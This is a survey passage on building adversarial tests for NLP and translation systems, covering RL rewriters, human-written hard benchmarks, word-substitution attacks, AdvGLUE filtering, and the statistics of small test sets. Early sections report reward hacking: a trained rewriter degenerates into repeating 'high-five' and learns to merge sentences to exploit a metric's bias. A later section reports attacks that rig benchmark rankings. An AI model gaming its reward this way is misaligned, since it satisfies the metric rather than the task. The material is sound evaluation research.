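In the best version, QE was the average COMETKiwi score for Italian translations by two small systems, a 600-million-parameter NLLB model and an OPUS model. On the WMT 2025 texts used in training, the rewrites lowered this score from 0.63 to 0.48. With the same instructions but no training, Llama produced rewrites that scored 0.64. On the WMT 2024 texts, which the trained model had not seen in training, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

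Zogaj and colleagues had to stop the training at the right moment. One original text was a prediction that Guinness would lose its cool, ending "Cheers to that!" After 2,000 training steps, the rewrite was "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked. Raise a glass to that!" After 3,000 steps, it was just "high-five" repeated seven times, and the estimated quality was even lower. By step 3,500, the most common pair of neighbouring words in the rewrites was "high high", which occurred 1,965 times, compared with 29 for the most common pair in the original texts. The model had learned to produce a phrase that lowered the scores whatever the source text was about, despite the penalties for grammar and meaning.

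The chosen version, from step 2,000, did better with human raters than ATO had. Ten native German speakers rated German translations by NLLB, although the training had used only Italian. On a scale from 1 to 100, translation quality fell from 56.5 for the original texts to 41.3 for the rewrites. Grammar fell by only 2.6 points and naturalness by 7.1. The rewrites that people found less natural did not have significantly worse translations, so clumsy English probably doesn't explain most of the fall.

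This is the strongest human evidence for any of the three generators, but it comes from testing a weak translation system. Peters and Martins had found that OPUS models were much more fragile than larger systems when the input contained typos. Zogaj and colleagues did not test a strong system, so their rewrites may expose weaknesses that the leading systems no longer have.

### When the target is also the judge

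Most of the main results are measured with the same scores that the generator was designed to lower. MT-breaker selects texts using the same two estimates that later measure their difficulty, and Zogaj and colleagues used COMETKiwi for both the reward and the evaluation. A generator can lower such a score by producing texts that are translated worse, or texts whose translations the estimator mistakenly scores too low.

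Zogaj and colleagues showed the second possibility when they trained another version of their rewriter with Sentinel as the reward. This version got the lowest Sentinel score of all their models, but the average COMETKiwi score rose from 0.63 to 0.66, so by that measure the rewrites were slightly easier to translate than the originals. The model had learned to join several sentences into one very long one. This lowered the Sentinel score because Sentinel overrates the difficulty of long texts, as Proietti and colleagues had already found.

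ATO also used Sentinel as its target. Kalikman and colleagues recognised that judging the results with Sentinel would be circular, so they used other metrics and human raters. xCOMET scores fell, but random replacements lowered them even more, so the fall may have come largely from the damage to the English.

Even an estimator that played no part in writing a text can be wrong about its translations. The clearest evidence comes from *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a test set written by people. Contributors wrote or collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages, most of them short texts, while watching up to ten systems translate them. At least eight in ten of the machine translations had to fail. Each example comes with a human translation and rules describing specific mistakes to look for, and a language model checks whether a translation follows every rule.

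One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" as "sestry", the Czech word for female nurses. The rule forbids this word because the nurses must be men. A general estimator has to detect the error without the rule, and it may miss it for the same reason the translation systems did.

The table shows results for the human translations and the six systems whose output people also rated. The raters judged a sample of 317 examples before they had seen the rules.

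| Translator | Follows all rules | Human rating | COMETKiwi | MetricX without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1% | 81.4 | 60.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 77.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.7% | 63.7 | 66.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2% | 61.1 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 57.7 | 66.5 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 52.9 | 67.0 | 82.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 39.4 | 69.8 | 82.8 |

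COMETKiwi ranks these translators almost exactly backwards, with human translations lowest and Google Translate highest. MetricX, which MT-breaker uses, does nearly the same. The metrics may score a literal translation that stays close to the source higher than a freer one that gets an idiom right. They are probably more reliable on ordinary text, since the contributors selected texts that machines translate badly. But the generators are meant to produce hard texts, and the suggestions in Zogaj and colleagues' prompt include idioms. A generator that looks for low scores could keep a text whose translation is free but correct and discard one whose translation is literal and wrong.

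The rules are themselves biased towards the human translations, because the same person wrote both. As a partial check on this, human raters also scored the translations. They too put the human translations first, but only 4.4 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much smaller lead than under the rules. When the raters saw the rules, the lead grew to 22.7 points.

Vilém Zouhar, who worked on all the methods in this section, and the benchmark's other authors now describe machine-written hard texts as often unnatural and of little help in explaining why real texts are difficult. Their results show one reason why language models are not yet good at writing such tests. The models could seldom predict a mistake, although they could usually avoid it once somebody had pointed it out. On average, the models tested followed all the rules in 7.2% of cases when they saw only the source text, 12.9% when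 they first wrote their own rules, and 89.8% when they were also shown the human-written rules.

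## Scale, coverage and control across the cases

The seven kinds of adversarial test make different trade-offs between scale, coverage and control. The table compares one example of each.

| Test | Who or what writes the items | Items | Human labour | Phenomena reached | One cause per failure? | How people checked validity | Built against a target system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent distractors | Program, then crowdworkers | 1,000 questions | Eight workers per distractor | Changed names, numbers and antonyms | Seldom | Workers vetted the sentences and answered the questions | Partly: keeps the worst of several versions |
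| English-French challenge set | Experts | 108 sentences | Expert writing, three judges per translation | 26 subcategories of divergence | Usually | Experts wrote each sentence and its reference | No |
| Burlot and Yvon's sentence pairs and sets | Program | 18,500 sentences | Writing the rules | 14 grammatical tests | Usually, but some sentences are odd | Hand check of two tests | No |
| Spelling noise | Program | Any text with a translation | Almost none | Four kinds of scrambling or typo, plus recorded misspellings | Spelling, but many words change at once | None | No |
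| Contrast sets (five question-answering datasets) | Experts | 3,606 edited items | 144 hours | Whatever the original dataset tests | If the experts record each edit's purpose | Experts answered samples from two of the five | No |
| *Beat the AI* questions | Crowdworkers facing a live model | 36,000 questions | About $27,000 | Wide, but skewed towards the model's weaknesses | Seldom | Three other workers answered each test question | Yes |
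| MT-breaker texts | Language model | 100 per system and language | None for writing | Open-ended | Seldom | Professionals translated the texts for one system and two languages | Yes |

### Writing and checking

There is no clear line between automated and hand-built tests. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) combined 14 methods of making adversarial items into AdvGLUE, a benchmark for classifying sentences and sentence pairs. They counted as "human-crafted" both AddSent's distractors and number problems that Naik and colleagues had generated with a rule-based program.

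The labor a test takes often depends more on how much its items are checked than on how they are written. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) estimates that an inference item takes at least one minute to write and 45 seconds to label. If ten people label each item, checking takes seven and a half minutes. Gardner and colleagues' experts spent about 2.4 minutes on each contrast-set item, but few other people checked the results. A language model can save the minute of writing, but somebody still has to check the item.

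### How precise the scores are

Suppose the items are a random sample and a system gets a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ items right. The 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Google's 68% on the 108 English-French sentences has a margin of error of about nine points. For a score of 36% on AddSent's 1,000 questions, roughly the average in 2017, the margin would be three points if every answer were either right or wrong. It is at most that, because F1 also gives partial credit, which can only reduce the variation between answers.

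Three judges rated each of Google's translations, but they nearly always agreed, so the extra ratings do not triple the effective sample size. By majority verdict, Google got 72 of the 108 sentences right, or 67%.

The subcategories are much less precise. No system got any of the three argument-switching sentences right. If a system's true success rate is $p$, it fails three independent sentences in a row with probability $(1-p)^3$. This equals 5% when

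$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

Three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, using a one-sided 95% bound. With 50 failures out of 50, the bound would be about 6%.

These calculations only partly apply to sentences that experts chose. Isabelle and colleagues picked each sentence because it was difficult, so the score does not estimate performance on any body of real text, and a margin of error cannot correct for that. The margin is at best a rough guide to how much the score would change if the same experts wrote another 108 sentences. If they kept the same 26 subcategories, the score would probably change by less than nine points, because the mix of easy and hard ones would stay the same. If they chose new subcategories, it could change by more, because sentences in the same subcategory tend to succeed or fail together. For example, all three argument-switching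 sentences use the verb "miss", so they are closer to one observation than to three.

Two systems that take the same test should be compared item by item. In an invented example, system A gets 60 of 108 sentences right and system B gets 70. Their margins of error overlap, which might suggest that nobody can tell them apart. But the useful evidence is in the sentences that only one system gets right:

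- If B gets everything that A gets and ten more, the split is 10 to 0. Two equally good systems would produce a split that uneven about once in 500 tests.
- If A alone is right on 20 sentences and B alone on 30, equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about once in five tests.

The totals are the same in both cases, but only the first is good evidence that B is better. A researcher can make this comparison only if the results for each item are available.

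The number of items needed also depends on how difficult they are. Bowman and Dahl wrote that a few thousand items are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. The formula above suggests a factor closer to 12. Detecting a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many items if the variance stays the same, but scores near 98% have only about an eighth of the variance of scores near 80%.

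A test that is easy for good systems needs many items, which makes it expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. A test that is hard for good systems needs far fewer items, so adversarial tests have an advantage if their labels are reliable.

### Many items and many phenomena

The English-French challenge set covers more kinds of difficulty (26 subcategories) than Burlot and Yvon's much larger suite (14 tests). But it has only about four sentences per subcategory, whereas the suite has about 1,300 per test and so measures each kind of difficulty much more precisely.

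A large test set can also contain very few items from a given source. AdvGLUE's test set has 4,978 items, but only 57 come from AddSent. On those 57, the language model DeBERTa scored 54.4% and ELECTRA 52.6%, a difference of one item.

Experts can only write tests for difficulties they think of. Bowman and Dahl warned that experts tend to choose phenomena that researchers already study and consider important. Bowman and Dahl thought this focus was useful for diagnosing particular failures but harmful in a general benchmark, which should cover the full range of language in its domain.

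A search can find difficulties that nobody would have put on a list. A linguist planning an English-German challenge set would probably not have included "checkride", a pilots' term that MT-breaker found. But the search produces a failed sentence without an explanation, so somebody still has to work out whether the problem is one rare word, aviation vocabulary or compound nouns in general.

Automated search also misses some weaknesses. AdvGLUE gives some evidence of this because it tested the same models on items made in different ways. DeBERTa scored between 63% and 75% on the five groups of items for which a program had searched for damaging word changes. It scored 52% on Naik and colleagues' number problems, 45% on CheckList's tests of negation and the order of events, and 23% on items from Adversarial NLI, which people wrote against live models.

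Models scored lower on the CheckList and number items than on the word edits, even though only the word edits had to fool three other models to get into the benchmark. However, the groups come from different tasks, some with two possible answers and some with three, and Wang and colleagues did not put the CheckList and number items through the same human filter. The comparison suggests that changing words misses some important weaknesses, but it cannot measure how many.

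Kaushik and colleagues found that writing test items against a live model can also narrow coverage. Bowman and Dahl raised the same concern about programs that keep only the items a model fails. If that model already performs well on a skill the task requires, the resulting test can leave the skill out entirely.

### Tracing a failure to one cause

A rule can control the form of an item exactly and still leave two possible causes of failure. In Naik and colleagues' negation test, a model could fail because of the negation or because of the extra words. A better control than "and true is true" would have been exactly as long as the phrase added in the negation test, so that the two differed only in the negation.

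Every contrastive pair includes this comparison. Bawden and colleagues' pronoun set is also balanced so that a model cannot succeed by always preferring one gender. Balanced blocks take effort to write, which is one reason the set has only 200 pairs.

A single hand-written item can have one clear cause of failure and still not support a general conclusion. French speakers usually say something like "I brushed myself the teeth" for "I brushed my teeth". Isabelle and colleagues found that Google's system handled this construction in the first and third persons but not in their second-person example. From only one of these sentences, they might have concluded that the system had learned the construction, or that it had not. Because they tested only one second-person sentence, it is also unclear whether the grammatical person or some other word caused the failure.

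A test generated by rules needs a control condition, while a hand-written test needs more sentences that test the same phenomenon with different vocabulary. CheckList's templates can provide both the control and the extra sentences.

### Do people still accept the answer?

Researchers have studied validity most closely for attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. Most of this work is on sentiment analysis and natural language inference, so it applies only indirectly to question answering and translation.

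TextFooler, one of the best-known attacks, finds the words that matter most to a classifier and replaces them with words that have similar vectors until the classifier changes its answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced the attack and reported that, in samples of 100 examples each, people gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of film reviews and 85% of inference pairs.

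Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, applied a stricter test by asking people whether the edits preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of another attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. One TextFooler edit turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker also found more errors after the edit in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

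The researchers then limited TextFooler to much closer synonyms and rejected any edit that added a grammar error. People now agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning, but the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset.

Most of the fall in success rate came from the limits on changes in meaning. On film reviews, the strict version succeeded 10.6% of the time. Removing the grammar check raised this only to 11.6%, while removing the limit on how far a new word's vector could be from the old one raised it to 52.9%. The strict limits probably excluded some valid edits too, so the fall does not measure exactly how many of the original successes were invalid.

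Looser limits also distorted the comparison between attacks. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, although it needed more than 40 times as many queries. One attack can therefore score higher than another only because its makers accepted worse test items.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, in which 378 people read reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. People chose the original label, positive or negative, for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The edits therefore account for roughly 17 of the 28 percentage points of error on the altered texts.

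The figure was 85.9% for TextFooler but only 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, barely better than guessing. BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. People also recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

TextFooler's good result here is compatible with its low rating for meaning. A film review's sentiment label can still be correct after an edit changes the review's details, but a translation has to preserve those details too. Studies that check only labels will therefore underestimate how often such edits would invalidate a translation test.

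Adversarial GLUE is often cited for the claim that about 90% of automatically generated attacks are invalid. Its abstract says that around 90% change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but the detailed figures are less extreme. Wang and colleagues first used automatic filters to remove items that did not fool all three of their models or that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining item, and it was kept only if at least four agreed on the original label. The table shows averages for five word-level attacks.

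| Dataset | Removed by automatic filters | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected, as a share of what people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI (inference) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE (inference) | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

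Most of the discarded items never reached a person, but people still rejected between half and three-quarters of the items they reviewed. Some of these rejections come from the four-out-of-five rule. The workers got 80% to 89% of ordinary examples right, so if their mistakes were independent, the rule would reject roughly 9% to 25% of unaltered examples. The automatic filters may also have raised the share of bad items. If an edit changes the correct answer, good models will give the new answer and the program will count them as fooled.

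People rejected 22% to 54% of the typo edits they saw, depending on the dataset, compared with 57% to 78% of TextFooler's synonym edits. Similarly, Michel and colleagues found that letter swaps usually preserved the source's meaning better than word replacements.

Adversarial texts that people rate highly can still transfer poorly to other models. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), people generally rated TextFooler's texts best among the attacks compared, but those texts transferred worst. AddSent's readable sentences, however, transferred much better than AddAny's gibberish.

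More recent work has tried to automate the checking. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that up to 87.9% of an attack's items can be invalid even when a program has checked their similarity to the originals. It proposes using an open language model, trained on about 13,000 examples prepared with the help of GPT-4, to score whether an edit preserves the meaning. Attacks can use the score to avoid bad edits. But people still need to check a sample, since the language models that Tang and Qu tested missed many bad items.

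### What should a benchmark measure?

Language models were reaching human scores on standard tests soon after the tests came out, yet they still made simple mistakes. In April 2021, two papers took opposite approaches to this problem.

Bowman and Dahl wanted to keep conventional tests and improve them. In their view, a good benchmark should cover all the language skills its task requires, have reliable labels, contain enough items to detect real differences and avoid rewarding social bias. They argued that selecting items a current model fails achieves none of this and encourages developers to build models that are different but not better.

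If models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 questions but have only 20 failures in common, A will score 0% and B will score 80% on the questions that A failed. On the questions that B failed, the scores will be reversed, although the models are equally accurate on the full set.

Phang and colleagues later found this kind of bias in real filtered tests. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, showed that a test-maker can produce it on purpose. They edited 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and gave them to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary attacks lowered the models' scores by similar amounts, with gaps rarely above five points. But they could search for edits that made one chosen model fail while the others still answered correctly, and such edits could change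 the ranking.

Kiela and colleagues argued that worst-case performance, not average performance, is the right target for systems that deal with people in critical settings. People trying to cause failures can find these worst cases, so the Dynabench website measures how often they succeed. It divides the number of errors that other people have confirmed by the total number of examples. For question answering, this rate was 33.7% over 36,406 examples.

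They answered several objections directly:

- The questions may be unnatural. They agreed that this was a real risk and recommended testing on ordinary data as well.
- Writers may chase one weakness after another while models forget what they had learned. Developers should therefore keep testing on all the earlier rounds.
- The questions may depend too much on one model. Using several models with different designs can reduce this, but nobody can include models that don't exist yet.
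- Scores from different rounds are not comparable. Researchers already accept this at WMT, which uses new test sets each year.
- The method is expensive. An example for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary inference datasets, but Kiela and colleagues hoped that the harder items would stay useful for longer.

Later evidence supports Bowman and Dahl on comparing models, since the choice of target can change how models rank. It partly supports Kiela and colleagues on training, because adversarial data eventually did better in the experiment with 20 rounds of data collection. Kiela and colleagues also hoped that such tests would last longer, but the results have been mixed. On two of the four datasets that Sung and colleagues studied, skilled models were ahead of skilled people by 2024.

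The two positions also overlap. Bowman and Dahl approved of adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems, and Dynabench's error rate measures something very similar. They disagree mainly about what to do with the questions afterwards. Using one model's failures as a fixed test for other models creates the unfairness that Bowman and Dahl described, but counting how many attempts it takes to fool each model does not. That count depends on the writers' skill and effort, so every system would need writers of similar ability, with the same time and pay.

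### Matching the method to the purpose

For diagnosis, a developer can start with a small hand-written set that covers many phenomena, since even a few sentences can show where to look. The developer can then generate many controlled examples of whatever failed. For example, if a system failed all three "miss" sentences, the developer could write templates with other verbs that reverse their subject and object in translation, plus matched sentences with verbs that don't. Contrast sets are similarly useful for reading comprehension, especially when the experts label the purpose of each edit.

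Ranking systems requires a fixed set of items chosen without using any of the competing systems. To find out which system will work better on news articles, testers should compare the systems item by item on a random sample of news articles. If a random sample is too easy for the best systems, the test needs more items or a way of choosing hard ones that favours no competitor. A challenge set can rank systems on the phenomena it covers but, as the English-Russian suite showed, not reliably on overall quality. Zouhar and colleagues suggested another option, which is to attack each system separately.

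Searching for the worst case requires access to the target, and the adversary should adapt to it, as gradient edits, MT-breaker and people working against a live model all do. The results should include the number of attempts and the share of failures that people confirmed as valid. Professionals should also translate or answer a sample, since some of MT-breaker's texts were hard for people too. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety, because a better adversary might still find failures.

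Tracking progress over several years is difficult with any single test. A fixed test gives comparable scores until systems nearly solve it or its items enter their training data. New rounds of questions keep a test difficult, but a lower score may only mean that the questions got harder. Running older systems on each new set shows whether they did, because any change in an old system's score must come from the test. Kiela and colleagues recommended keeping the old sets as well, which would show whether a new system has lost an ability that an earlier one had.
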